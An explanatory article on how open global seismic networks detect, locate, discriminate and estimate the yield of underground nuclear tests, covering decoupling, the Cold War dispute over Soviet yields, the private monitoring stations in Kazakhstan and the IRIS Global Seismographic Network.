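# Open global seismic networks and the independent verification of nuclear tests

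## How seismic waves reveal an underground explosion

Independent verification of nuclear tests means that people outside government check a claim that a state has or has not exploded a nuclear device. Most of the evidence comes from seismology, the study of earthquakes and the waves they send through the Earth. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 barred its signatories from testing in the atmosphere, under water or in space, and every known test since China's last atmospheric explosion in 1980 has been underground. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), an expert review of test-ban monitoring, seismology is the most effective technology for monitoring underground tests.

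Two worldwide networks supply much of the seismic data. The Global Seismographic Network, about 150 stations funded mostly by US science agencies, publishes its waveforms (continuous records of ground motion) for anyone to download. The International Monitoring System (IMS) was set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which most states have signed but which is not in force. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, sends IMS data to governments and restricts others' access.

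### Waves from an explosion and from a fault

A nuclear device releases its energy in less than a microsecond. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, describes how this produces seismic waves. Gas at about a million degrees vaporises the nearest rock and opens a cavity, while a shock wave travels outward and crushes the rock beyond. The shock weakens as it spreads, and past a certain distance it only squeezes the rock, which then springs back. These oscillations travel on as seismic waves.

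Some seismic waves, called body waves, pass through the Earth's interior. P ("primary") waves are compressions, like sound, in which the rock moves back and forth along the direction of travel. In S ("secondary") waves, the rock moves sideways, like a rope shaken at one end. S waves travel at about 60 percent of the speed of P waves, so they arrive later. Surface waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, arrive last and usually have the largest amplitude.

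An explosion pushes outward equally on all sides, so it produces nearly pure P waves. An earthquake happens when two blocks of crust slip past each other along a fault. This shearing motion produces mostly S waves, plus weaker P waves that start as a push in some directions and a pull in others. Real explosions also produce some S waves, because cavities are uneven and because the blast can release stress already stored in the rock. Since both sources produce both kinds of wave, telling them apart requires measurement.

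### Detection and arrays

Modern seismometers respond to ground movements about the size of an atom, but their detection of weak signals is limited by noise from wind, ocean waves and traffic, which keep the ground moving all the time. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the standard detector at the CTBTO's International Data Centre (IDC). The detector compares the average amplitude in a short time window with the average in a long one and registers an arrival when the ratio passes a preset level. Filtering the record first, to keep the frequencies where the signal is strong relative to the noise, often makes arrivals much easier to detect.

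An array, a cluster of seismometers typically spread over a few kilometres, can detect weaker waves than a single instrument. An analyst shifts the seismometers' records in time so that a wave from a chosen direction lines up on all of them, then adds the records together. If the wave has amplitude s at each of N sensors, the aligned signals add up to N × s. Noise of typical size n at each sensor adds up to only √N × n, because it is out of step from one sensor to the next and partly cancels. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of √N.

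Sixteen sensors give a gain of four at best, equivalent to 0.6 of a magnitude unit. The NORESS array in Norway had 25 sensors within a circle 3 km across, for a theoretical gain of five. Kitov notes that the real gain is always somewhat lower, partly because the wave does not line up perfectly across the array. Arrays also show the direction a wave came from, whereas analysts using a network of single stations have to work it out from timing.

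### Location

A good station may detect hundreds of signals a day, many of them local. Analysts first work out which signals at different stations belong to the same event, a step they call association. Then they solve for the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time. A computer starts with a trial location and time, predicts when the waves should reach each station, compares the predictions with the observed arrivals and adjusts the trial values until the mismatch is as small as possible.

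The delay between the P and S waves gives a rough distance to the source, even from one station. If P waves travel through the crust at 6 km a second and S waves at 3.6, a delay of 33 seconds means the source is about 300 km away.

Weak arrivals are hard to time, and seismologists don't know the speed of waves through every body of rock, so they estimate an event's location as an ellipse on the map rather than a point. The size of the ellipse matters because the CTBT limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 18 km in radius. The National Research Council reported that new models of the crust beneath Eurasia could locate small events to within that area or a smaller one.

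Seismologists can locate an explosion far more precisely when they already know the location of an earlier event nearby, because waves from both events cross almost the same rock and most of the model's errors cancel. The Seismological Society of America (2018) described a study in which Lian-Feng Zhao and colleagues used this method on North Korea's test of September 2017. Their reference was the country's first test, in 2006, which satellite images of surface damage had located. They placed the 2017 test about 3.6 km northwest of it.

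Location also distinguishes many earthquakes from explosions. An event that is definitely deeper than about 10 km is unlikely to be an explosion, because nobody digs that deep. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that depth or a location implausible for an explosion was enough to classify over 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes.

### Discrimination

For the remainder, seismologists compare the sizes of different waves. The older method uses two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude, mb, is calculated from the amplitude of the first P waves, corrected for distance and depth and averaged over the stations that recorded the event. Surface-wave magnitude, Ms, does the same for surface waves. Both scales are logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold change in amplitude. A shallow earthquake has a larger Ms than an explosion of the same mb, so plotting Ms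 against mb separates earthquakes from explosions. The method works at long range, but Ms can't be measured for small events whose surface waves are weaker than the background noise.

The newer method divides the amplitude of the P waves by that of the S waves at stations a few hundred to about 1,500 km away. A high ratio points to an explosion. William Walter and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the ratio separated all six of North Korea's declared tests from natural earthquakes in the region. It also separated historic tests from earthquakes in the western United States.

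P/S ratios separate explosions from earthquakes better at high frequencies. In actual records, Walter, Matzel and colleagues (2007) found poor separation near 1 cycle per second and good separation above about 3, although simple models of the source had predicted higher ratios for explosions across the whole spectrum. Kim, Fisk and Bottone likewise describe ratios measured at frequencies above 3 or 4 cycles per second as an efficient way to classify earthquakes, quarry blasts and nuclear explosions at distances of up to about 2,000 km.

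The P/S method is an empirical rule. According to *An Overview of P/S Methods of Discriminating Explosions from Earthquakes*, seismologists still do not fully understand how explosions generate S waves, so they cannot fully predict how the P/S ratio will vary with depth, geology or the size of the explosion. Analysts calibrate the method for each region, because a ratio typical of explosions in one place can be close to that of earthquakes in another.

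Sources also disagree somewhat about how small an event the method can reliably identify. The National Research Council cited cases where high-frequency regional signals identified explosions of only a few tons. But *Seismic discrimination of controlled explosions and earthquakes near Mount St. Helens* reports that the ratio is effective for events of magnitude 4 and above at 200 km or more, and less clearly effective for smaller events at shorter range. This uncertainty matters because disputed events tend to be small.

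### From magnitude to yield

Yield is the energy of an explosion, in tons or kilotons of TNT equivalent. For explosions in one region, magnitude rises with the logarithm of yield:

mb = a + b log10(Y), with Y in kilotons.

The constant *a* depends mostly on how well the rock between source and stations carries P waves, and the slope *b* depends mostly on how the depth of burial changes with yield. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote the two standard pairs of values. For hard rock at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site, *a* is 4.45 and *b* is 0.75. For well-contained shots below the water table in Nevada, *a* is 3.92 and *b* is 0.81.

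For a 1-kiloton explosion, the second term is zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The magnitude is therefore a, which is 4.45 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and 3.92 in Nevada. P waves from the Kazakh explosion are about 3.4 times as large because the old, stable crust there absorbs less of their energy.

An analyst who measures mb 4.45 for an explosion at Semipalatinsk but estimates its yield with the Nevada formula gets log10(Y) = (4.45 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 0.65, or about 4.5 kilotons. This is more than four times the actual yield, and an error of this kind lay behind the Cold War dispute over Soviet yields.

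The published coefficients vary. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* has a slightly different fit for Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site, and the National Research Council uses its own values for Nevada.

| Formula | mb of a 1-kiloton shot | Yield implied by mb 4.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk: 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y) | 4.45 | 1.0 kt |
| Shagan River: 4.48 + 0.79 log10(Y) | 4.48 | 0.9 kt |
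| Nevada, as Khalturin and colleagues quote it: 3.92 + 0.81 log10(Y) | 3.92 | 4.5 kt |
| Nevada, National Research Council: 4.05 + 0.75 log10(Y) | 4.05 | 3.4 kt |

Magnitude-yield curves differ much less between fits for the same site than between sites. For a test site with no announced yields, an analyst has to judge which curve suits the geology, and that choice can affect the yield estimate more than the quality of the measurement does. Seismologists are still refining the curves. Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, derived a new one from the announced yields of Soviet civil-engineering shots.

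The yield estimate also depends on the assumed burial depth. The slope of 0.75 reflects the practice of burying bigger devices deeper to contain them. For explosions at a constant depth, the slope is 1.0. The National Research Council uses that value below mb 4 because it considers testers unlikely to bury very small devices as shallowly as a slope of 0.75 would imply. At mb 3.4 in Kazakh-type rock, the estimated yield is about 90 tons with a slope of 1.0 and about 40 tons with a slope of 0.75.

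### The smallest event a network can record

The detection threshold is the smallest event that a given set of stations records reliably in a given region. The National Research Council defines "reliably" as a 90 percent probability of detection at enough stations (three or more) to locate the event. For the IMS primary stations operating in late 2007, the Council put the threshold at mb 3.8 worldwide and 3.4 for Asia, Europe and North Africa. Those magnitudes correspond to yields of about 220 and 90 tons in hard rock that carries waves well, and 560 and 220 tons in regions that carry them poorly, such as Iran.

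Threshold maps rest partly on simulation, and a bulletin can miss events that the maps suggest are detectable. For a stretch of central Asia that includes China's Lop Nor test site, Kitov estimates that the IDC's reviewed bulletin is complete only down to about mb 4.0. The maps show how large an event must be for enough stations to record it, while Kitov's figure also reflects whether the event survives the whole processing chain. A smaller explosion could therefore be missing from the bulletin even if enough stations recorded it. Kitov proposes searching the waveforms for close matches to a past event from the same place, which he says can lower the threshold tenfold. He has tried this on the day in June 2020 when, according to US officials, China secretly tested at Lop Nor.

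When an event is small, distance matters more than the number of stations. Seismologists call a station regional if it lies within about 1,600 km of the source and teleseismic if it is farther away. Teleseismic P waves lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 km, so distant stations can detect small explosions along a favourable path. The NORESS array recorded a 0.25-kiloton Soviet test from 3,800 km away with a signal about 30 times the noise.

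Identifying such an event is harder. The P/S ratio depends on high-frequency waves, which fade quickly with distance, and adding more distant stations does not recover them. One or two nearby stations may be enough to identify an explosion below a kiloton that many remote ones could only detect. The National Research Council put the threshold for well-coupled explosions (those that pass their energy efficiently into the rock) at roughly 200 tons for global monitoring and 20 tons for regional monitoring of the countries that most concern the United States. But regional waves travel through the crust and upper mantle, the most complicated part of the Earth, and analysts can easily misread them without local calibration.

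### Decoupling

All of these yields apply only if the tester does not try to hide the explosion. Decoupling means firing the device in a large cavity, which spreads the pressure over a wide wall and weakens the seismic waves that leave the site. If the cavity is big enough that the wall flexes without breaking, the explosion is fully decoupled. At low frequencies the signal may then be 70 times smaller, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. That would lower the magnitude by about 1.8 units, reducing a 1-kiloton shot at Semipalatinsk from mb 4.45 to about 2.6. At high frequencies the signal is probably reduced only by a factor of 7 to 10, which is another reason to have stations nearby.

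Both the United States and the Soviet Union tried decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large cavity to weaken its seismic waves, but it is hard to do in secret. Kitov puts the cavity for about 1 kiloton at roughly 20 m in radius, and it should be spherical; chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like chambers have reduced the signal by a factor of only about 5 to 10. The testers must dispose of the excavated rock without attracting attention. Gas may also escape through cracks in hard rock, and the National Research Council considers such leaks more likely from a decoupled explosion than from an ordinary one. Thick salt contains an explosion best, which limits the choice of sites.

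Estimates of the largest explosion a tester could hide have fallen. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment judged decoupling not credible above 10 kilotons. A 2002 study, which the National Research Council endorsed ten years later, concluded that with a complete IMS no state could confidently hide a test above 1 or 2 kilotons. The National Academies, the council's parent body, added that a tester in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kiloton, even with full decoupling, to keep the chance of IMS detection at 10 percent or less. These estimates use different criteria, so they are not strictly comparable, but evasion remains possible below about a kiloton.

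### Chemical or nuclear?

Seismology can identify an explosion but cannot show that it was nuclear, because a chemical charge of the same size, fired all at once in the same sort of hole, produces similar waves. Khalturin and colleagues compared hundreds of chemical explosions with Soviet nuclear tests and found no apparent systematic difference in how efficiently the best-coupled shots of each kind turn energy into seismic waves. In 1993 the United States fired about 1.3 kilotons of chemical explosive underground in Nevada. The magnitude was 4.1, close to the 4.0 predicted by the Nevada formula, which is based on nuclear tests.

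The mining industry sets off several million tons of explosive a year, but most mine blasts produce weak seismic signals because miners fire many small charges in sequence ("ripple firing") to break rock efficiently. Khalturin and colleagues found that such blasts typically fall 1.5 to 2 magnitude units below a well-coupled shot with the same total charge. One blast at Zhuhai in China used more than 11,000 tons of explosive to level a hilltop for an airport, but its magnitude was no greater than that of a single 9-ton charge in Kazakhstan. Hiding a nuclear test behind a mine blast is still one of two evasion methods, along with decoupling, that the National Research Council thinks worth serious discussion.

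Size alone is almost enough to show that a large underground explosion was nuclear, though this doesn't hold for explosions below a kiloton. By the Semipalatinsk formula, a magnitude 6 explosion has a yield of more than 100 kilotons, and nobody has a plausible reason or means to pack 100,000 tons of chemical explosive into one underground chamber.

Confirmation that the explosion was nuclear then has to come from radioactive material. A nuclear explosion creates isotopes of xenon, a gas that does not react with rock and can seep to the surface days or weeks later. The proportions of these isotopes help to distinguish a bomb from a reactor. However, the wind may carry the gas away from every sampling station, or too little may escape to be detected. Inspectors on the ground could look for xenon and radioactive argon, which forms when neutrons strike calcium in the surrounding soil, but the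 CTBT allows such inspections only once it enters into force.

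## 1961–1996: building seismic networks whose data anyone could use

The first worldwide seismic network with public records grew out of the first negotiations on a test ban. In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva and outlined a system of control posts to monitor a ban. New American data then suggested that the system would identify fewer small underground explosions than the experts had thought. At the State Department's request, President Eisenhower's science adviser appointed a Panel on Seismic Improvement, chaired by the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner, to look for ways to make up the shortfall. The panel issued its reports between January and March 1959.

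The panel advised inspectors to set up seismometers quickly around the site of a suspicious event, because any aftershocks they recorded would help to show that the event had been an earthquake. It also thought the underlying science was weak. According to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, the panel's members believed that seismology had received less support than many other sciences, and that vigorous research was certain to bring improvements nobody could yet predict.

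The panel conceived Vela Uniform, a Defense Department research programme for identifying underground nuclear explosions. The National Academies describe seismology before Vela as relatively primitive and in need of basic upgrading. Only a few stations had calibrated instruments, so when one station recorded a larger wave than another, seismologists often could not tell whether the ground had moved more there or the instrument had magnified the motion more.

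To recognise explosions, the government first needed to know much more about earthquakes. Many of the people who could find out worked in universities, and they needed comparable records from all over the world. This is largely why a military need produced a public network. Secrecy would also have been hard to maintain at stations in foreign universities and observatories, whose staff had their own reasons for wanting the data.

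### The World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network

The US Coast and Geodetic Survey built the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN) under Vela Uniform, and its records begin in 1961. The National Academies put the original number of stations at 123. Most were at institutions with an established interest in seismology or good prospects for a research programme, and some were at sites chosen for their location or quiet ground. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* puts the number slightly lower, at about 115 at the network's peak in the early 1970s, spread over most of the non-communist world.

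All the stations had the same types of instrument. They ran at different magnifications, from 750 to 6,000 for waves with a period of 15 seconds, but each record carried a calibration pulse at its beginning and end. A seismologist could use the pulse to work out how the instrument responded at each frequency, and so compare amplitudes from any two stations. The designers also shaped the instruments' response to pick up surface waves from very small events, so comparing Ms with mb could separate earthquakes from explosions at lower magnitudes than before.

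The Survey copied the paper records onto film and sold the copies at cost, so a seismologist could study an explosion in Kazakhstan without owning a seismometer or holding a security clearance. The WDC for Seismology, Denver, a data centre run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), also kept records from 1961 onwards in a building open to visitors. Many of the films survive. Legacy Seismic Data, a catalogue of old recordings, includes scans of films from the USGS laboratory in Albuquerque, and *World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network* (Peterson and Hutt, 2014) gives the formulas for converting the traces into ground motion.

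The network let seismologists detect and locate many more earthquakes, and the maps they drew from its data helped establish plate tectonics. The National Academy of Sciences credits Vela Uniform with spurring and funding much of the growth of seismology in this period.

The US Air Force meanwhile ran its own network to monitor foreign tests and kept the records secret. The government also classified the constants it used to convert magnitudes into yields, as the Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1988. Outside scientists could read an official conclusion about a Soviet test but not repeat the calculation behind it. They could still make their own estimate from public records.

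### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. The US Senate did not consent to ratification for many years, but both governments said they would observe the limit. To check compliance, American analysts had to measure the yields of explosions at test sites they could not visit.

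The largest Soviet explosions just after the limit took effect had an mb of about 5.8. Over the next few years the maximum rose to about 6.2. Whether this meant that the Soviet Union was cheating depended on the formula used to convert magnitude into yield. For an mb of 6.1, the Nevada formula quoted by Khalturin and colleagues gives:

log10(Y) = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, or about 490 kilotons.

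The formula for Semipalatinsk gives:

log10(Y) = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.20, or about 160 kilotons.

The Nevada result is more than three times the treaty limit. The Semipalatinsk result is close enough to the limit that ordinary measurement error could explain the difference.

At the time, the Soviet Union had announced the yields of only a few explosions, so American analysts could not fit a curve for Semipalatinsk. Instead, they subtracted a correction, known as the bias, from the Soviet magnitude and then used the Nevada curve. Everyone involved eventually accepted that some correction was necessary, but they disagreed about its size.

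A few tenths of a unit made a large difference. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the Nevada relation for large explosions as log10(Y) = 1.25 mb − 4.95. Applied to an explosion of mb 6.1, their formula produces these yields:

| Bias subtracted | Who used it | Corrected mb | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody by the 1980s | 6.10 | about 470 kt |
| 0.20 | US government from 1977 | 5.90 | about 270 kt |
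| 0.35 | Sykes and colleagues | 5.75 | about 170 kt |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh, for Semipalatinsk | 5.65 | about 130 kt |

Jack Evernden, a geophysicist later at the USGS, and John Filson had demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s. Evernden and Marsh write that the Defense Department sponsored this work and cleared it for publication, but the government refused to accept the conclusion. In 1977 officials conceded that P-wave amplitudes vary from site to site and adopted a correction of 0.2, although according to Evernden and Marsh the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4. This account comes from one of the main participants in the dispute, and the officials' reasons for choosing 0.2 never became public.

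In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The charge seems to have rested partly on several explosions at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site, that had a much larger mb than American tests of 150 kilotons. It also seems to have rested on an increase in the size of the largest explosions about two years after the treaty was signed, as if the Soviet Union had obeyed the limit at first and then stopped.

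### How outside scientists estimated the yields

The critics' best evidence came from surface waves. P waves from Nevada lose energy in the hot rock of the upper mantle beneath the test site. Surface waves with a period of 20 seconds largely bypass that rock, so an explosion of a given yield in hard rock should have about the same Ms wherever it takes place. Evernden and Marsh use this formula:

log10(Y) = 0.762 Ms − 1.

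An Ms of 4.2, for example, corresponds to about 160 kilotons in either country.

Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleague Ines Cifuentes calculated body-wave magnitude (mb) and surface-wave magnitude for 33 Soviet explosions. Without correction, the Nevada mb curve gave yields three to four times larger than those estimated from surface waves. Subtracting a bias of 0.35 from mb brought the two sets of estimates together for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic. Evernden and Marsh thought 0.45 fitted Semipalatinsk better.

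A serious objection to this method was that the stress an explosion releases from the surrounding rock may distort Ms. But this release also produces Love waves, sideways-shaking surface waves that a pure explosion hardly generates. Sykes and Cifuentes therefore calibrated their mb curve only with explosions that had released little or no stress. They found that the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons.

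Evernden also had a method that did not use surface waves. The hot rock that weakens P waves also slows them down, so late arrivals indicate how much energy the waves have lost. Soviet seismologists had published arrival times from several stations for decades, including one at Semipalatinsk. Evernden compared these with arrivals in North America and estimated the bias at 0.45, with an uncertainty of 0.02. Another group estimated it from how much high-frequency energy the waves had lost and reportedly got 0.35, although its assumptions could have put that figure off by as much as 0.1.

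The Office of Technology Assessment published Sykes's results for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986. He and his colleagues took the P-wave data from USGS reports and from the bulletins of the International Seismological Centre, a body in England that collects readings from thousands of stations. They calculated the surface-wave magnitudes themselves. Using a bias of 0.35, they estimated an average yield of 153 kilotons from P waves alone and 150 kilotons when they added surface waves where available. Adding surface waves lowered the largest estimate, for a test in December 1981, from 176 to 161 kilotons.

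Evernden and Marsh estimated higher yields, averaging about 175 kilotons for the five largest explosions, even though they used a larger bias, which lowers the estimate. The disagreement must therefore come from other parts of the two calculations, such as the magnitude-yield curves. Evernden and Marsh suspected that a slightly wrong curve or some property of the rock explained the excess over 150 kilotons. They also argued that testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150 would have given the Soviet Union no technical advantage.

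Even with a perfect curve, the estimated yield of a single explosion would not have established whether a country was complying. If a country tests repeatedly at exactly 150 kilotons, random error will put about half of its estimated yields above the limit. With a bias below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests after the treaty's signing appeared to exceed 150 kilotons. The same method put a similar number of American tests over the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that all the estimates were within the range expected if both countries were complying.

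The increase in yields two years after the treaty was harder to interpret, because the argument was as much about Soviet intentions as about seismology. Yields at the same site had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. Some scientists suggested that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests from Novaya Zemlya to Kazakhstan.

Evernden and Marsh tried to use the pattern of tests as evidence for the bias they proposed. American weapons designers tested many devices at about 10 to 20 kilotons to develop the first stage of thermonuclear weapons, and Evernden and Marsh assumed that Soviet designers had to do much the same. Without a correction for bias, none of the estimated yields from the first three years of Soviet underground tests fell between 10 and 14 kilotons, and the most common were 80 to 112. When the estimates were corrected for a bias of 0.4 or more, the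 Soviet programme looked similar to the American one. This evidence is weaker than that from surface waves because it assumes that the two countries built similar weapons. The correction mattered for more than treaty compliance, since it reduced the estimated total yield of all Soviet underground tests from 59 megatons to 19.

Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, also found no evidence of Soviet cheating. Milo Nordyke, who led the laboratory's treaty verification programme, told a Senate committee in February 1987 that Soviet testing was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. The government raised its bias correction several times as the evidence accumulated, but kept the values secret. When Paul Richards of Columbia University told a House committee in 1986 about a recent revision, censors removed some key words from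 his testimony, and Evernden and Marsh had to guess them.

### Private seismometers near Semipalatinsk

Outside scientists had shown that the official correction was probably too small, but they still had to infer the properties of the Soviet site from a distance. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near Semipalatinsk. The agreement was a striking change in Soviet policy, which until the late 1980s made it a crime to let seismograms of Soviet nuclear explosions leave the country.

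*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the project. A team from the University of California San Diego, the University of Nevada and the University of Colorado set up the first station on 9 July 1986. Private donors, including the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the Ploughshares Fund, provided most of the American money. Thomas Cochran of the NRDC hoped the project would show that stations could be set up to monitor a test ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

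The three Kazakh stations were at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu. The agreement was reciprocal, so the team also chose three matching sites around the Nevada test site. The researchers first used portable equipment to find quiet locations. They then drilled boreholes 70 to 100 m deep into granite and put high-frequency instruments at the bottom, away from the wind, and other seismometers in vaults at the surface. The permanent equipment could take 250 samples a second and was meant to record everything from motions lasting an hour to vibrations of 100 cycles per second.

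The location was valuable for its geology, because the new stations were in the same stable region as the test site. Earlier regional records of Soviet tests came from stations to the south, in Iran, Afghanistan and India. Waves travelling to those countries crossed tectonically active regions, according to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards. Leith (1987), in a geological study for the USGS, found that the granite under Karkaralinsk and Bayanaul was the same type as the rock at the centre of Degelen mountain, which appeared to make up most of the central testing area.

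The first results showed how well this rock carries high-frequency waves. On 21 July 1986 the Karkaralinsk station recorded an event of mb 4.6 in southeastern Kazakhstan, 626 km away. The P waves were clearly above the noise up to at least 30 cycles per second, the highest frequency the temporary equipment let through.

Soviet scientists later set off three chemical explosions of known size, between 10 and 20 tons, so that the team could measure how the signals travelled. The stations recorded them at distances of 200 to 650 km. A station 255 km from a 10-ton explosion recorded it clearly, although waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at about the same time.

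These recordings mattered for the debate about decoupling. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a fully decoupled nuclear explosion of 2.6 to 3.8 kilotons would have an mb of about 3.0. In rock like this, it would still produce large signals at 10 to 20 cycles per second, where decoupling is less effective. Seismologists disagreed about how widely the result applied. Three small explosions in one region could not show how a network would perform across the Soviet Union, much of which has different geology.

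None of these early recordings was of a nuclear test, because the Soviet Union had suspended testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987. The project gave seismologists better information about wave paths near Semipalatinsk, but they still needed a nuclear explosion of known size there to determine the yields of past tests.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The American and Soviet governments agreed in December 1987 to measure explosions at each other's test sites. Under the Joint Verification Experiment, teams from both countries took part in a test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

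The American team used a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole next to the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it, and equipment at the surface measures how fast the intact part shortens. A larger explosion has a faster shock wave, so the speed gives the yield. The method avoids the bias because it doesn't depend on seismic waves that have crossed the mantle. But it requires precise drilling, because for a yield near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between cable and device changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

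The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX for every test above 50 kilotons. Many seismologists thought using it once or twice would be enough to calibrate the site. When the yield and magnitude of one explosion are known, an analyst can calculate the constant *a* in the magnitude-yield formula and apply it to other explosions in similar rock. The constant can also be applied to old records, so the experiment could test the earlier charges of cheating. Before the experiment, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that one could also argue the Soviet Union would probably not have offered to calibrate its site if it had been testing above the limit there.

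The government usually described its seismic yield estimates as accurate to a factor of two, which means that for a measured yield of 150 kilotons, the true yield had a 95 percent chance of lying between 75 and 300. By combining several kinds of waves, analysts could reduce the factor to about 1.5 or 1.6. With calibration they could expect a factor of 1.3, or a range of about 115 to 195 kilotons, matching the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX.

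Seismologists could compare their own estimates with the on-site measurements. One analysis of the first movement of the P waves put the Semipalatinsk explosion at 112 kilotons, within the treaty limit. Soviet scientists then published the yields of several earlier tests. Ringdal (1989) compared four of these with Norwegian seismic data and found that Lg waves, which travel through the crust, correlated much more closely with the yields than worldwide mb did. This was partly because explosions of the same yield differed by 0.13 mb units between two areas of the Shagan River site. With a magnitude-yield slope of 0.75, that difference changes the estimated yield by about 50 percent, so even a curve for the right test site needs local adjustment.

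The Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force in December 1990, after the two governments had agreed on new verification rules that included on-site measurements. Public seismic data had shown years earlier that the official estimates were weak, but checking the critics' figures directly took access to the test site and Soviet information that had been secret.

### IRIS and the Global Seismographic Network

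By then seismologists were replacing the WWSSN. Most of its stations recorded on photographic paper, which made detailed analysis of wave shapes slow. Some of the stations joined a Global Digital Seismograph Network in the 1970s, but the modernisation was uneven. A panel of the National Academies recommended digital recorders for about 50 WWSSN stations and stable funding for newer networks. It also called for a government facility to store and distribute the data, and warned that many researchers would need help using the data.

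American universities founded the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology (IRIS) in 1984 and published a science plan for a new global network the same year. The Seismological Society of America's *Global Seismology* (2025) says the Global Seismographic Network (GSN) was introduced in a 1988 IRIS proposal. The proposal also included a data centre and a shared pool of instruments, which would give university groups without their own stations access to existing records and equipment for new experiments.

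The GSN's designers wanted near-uniform coverage of the Earth and stations that could record the full range of its motions, from tides to the high-frequency waves of nearby earthquakes. The Kazakh stations of 1986 illustrate the technical standard, because the team configured them to meet the 1984 plan's specifications. They had sensitive channels for faint background noise and less sensitive ones for strong shaking, so that a large earthquake would not exceed the recording range.

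This broad range was useful for monitoring tests. A GSN station near an event can record both the slow surface waves needed for Ms and the high frequencies needed for the P/S ratio, even if nobody expected to study that event.

Two groups run the network. Project IDA, at the University of California San Diego, operates one part with National Science Foundation money provided through IRIS, according to its *Project Funding and Affiliated Organizations* page. Most of its stations are outside the United States. The USGS runs the other part from its seismological laboratory in Albuquerque. According to the USGS's *Global Seismographic Network* page, IRIS's data centre archives the network's data.

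The network also depends on local hosts, some of which have nuclear responsibilities. Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Center hosts two of Project IDA's stations, and a project of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission hosts another. The Geophysical Survey of the Russian Academy of Sciences hosts six. IRIS has had to keep the instruments consistent across all these sites as technology changes. According to IRIS's *GSN Review 2015* (2015), new standardised data recorders introduced after an outside review in 2003 improved the network's performance.

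### The argument for a "neighbourhood watch"

As governments prepared to negotiate a comprehensive test ban, supporters of the new network argued that it could help enforce one. *IRIS and Other Open Seismic Networks Could Be Crucial to Test‐Ban Regime* (Physics Today, 1993) made the claim in its title. Small explosions would matter more under a ban than they had under the 150-kiloton limit, and they are easiest to identify from nearby stations. Universities and earthquake agencies already had many such stations in places where a treaty network would have few.

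The National Science Foundation's *Global Neighborhood Watch* (1996), a press release issued in the week the United States signed the CTBT, described the treaty's planned seismic network of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. The network had to detect events of magnitude 4.25 (equivalent to about 1 kiloton) and above, and locate them to within 1,000 square kilometres. Greg van der Vink, director of planning at IRIS, who had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study of verification, called the official system in many cases only the "tip of the iceberg".

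Van der Vink's main example was Central Asia, where IRIS's regional networks in Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan covered some 10 million square kilometres. Their detection threshold averaged about one magnitude unit lower than the treaty required, which he said corresponded to explosions about 20 times smaller. Thresholds for earthquake networks in the United States averaged two units lower than required, which he said corresponded to explosions more than 200 times smaller.

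The factor of 20 follows from the standard slope of 0.75, since 10^(1/0.75) is about 21. The National Research Council uses a slope of 1.0 below mb 4. With that slope, lowering the threshold from 4.25 to 3.25 lets a network detect explosions about 12 times smaller. The smallest detectable explosion is then about 80 tons rather than 50, still a considerable improvement on 1 kiloton.

A bigger weakness is that the comparison used the treaty network's required performance, and the actual network turned out to be much better. The National Research Council's figure of mb 3.4 for Asia in late 2007 is close to the 3.25 implied by van der Vink's figure for Central Asia. The two estimates may define detection differently, so the gap is uncertain, but it is probably far less than a full magnitude unit.

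The press release was also about detection, which is easier than identification. Still, anyone planning a secret test would have to consider every seismometer in the region, including those installed to study earthquakes.

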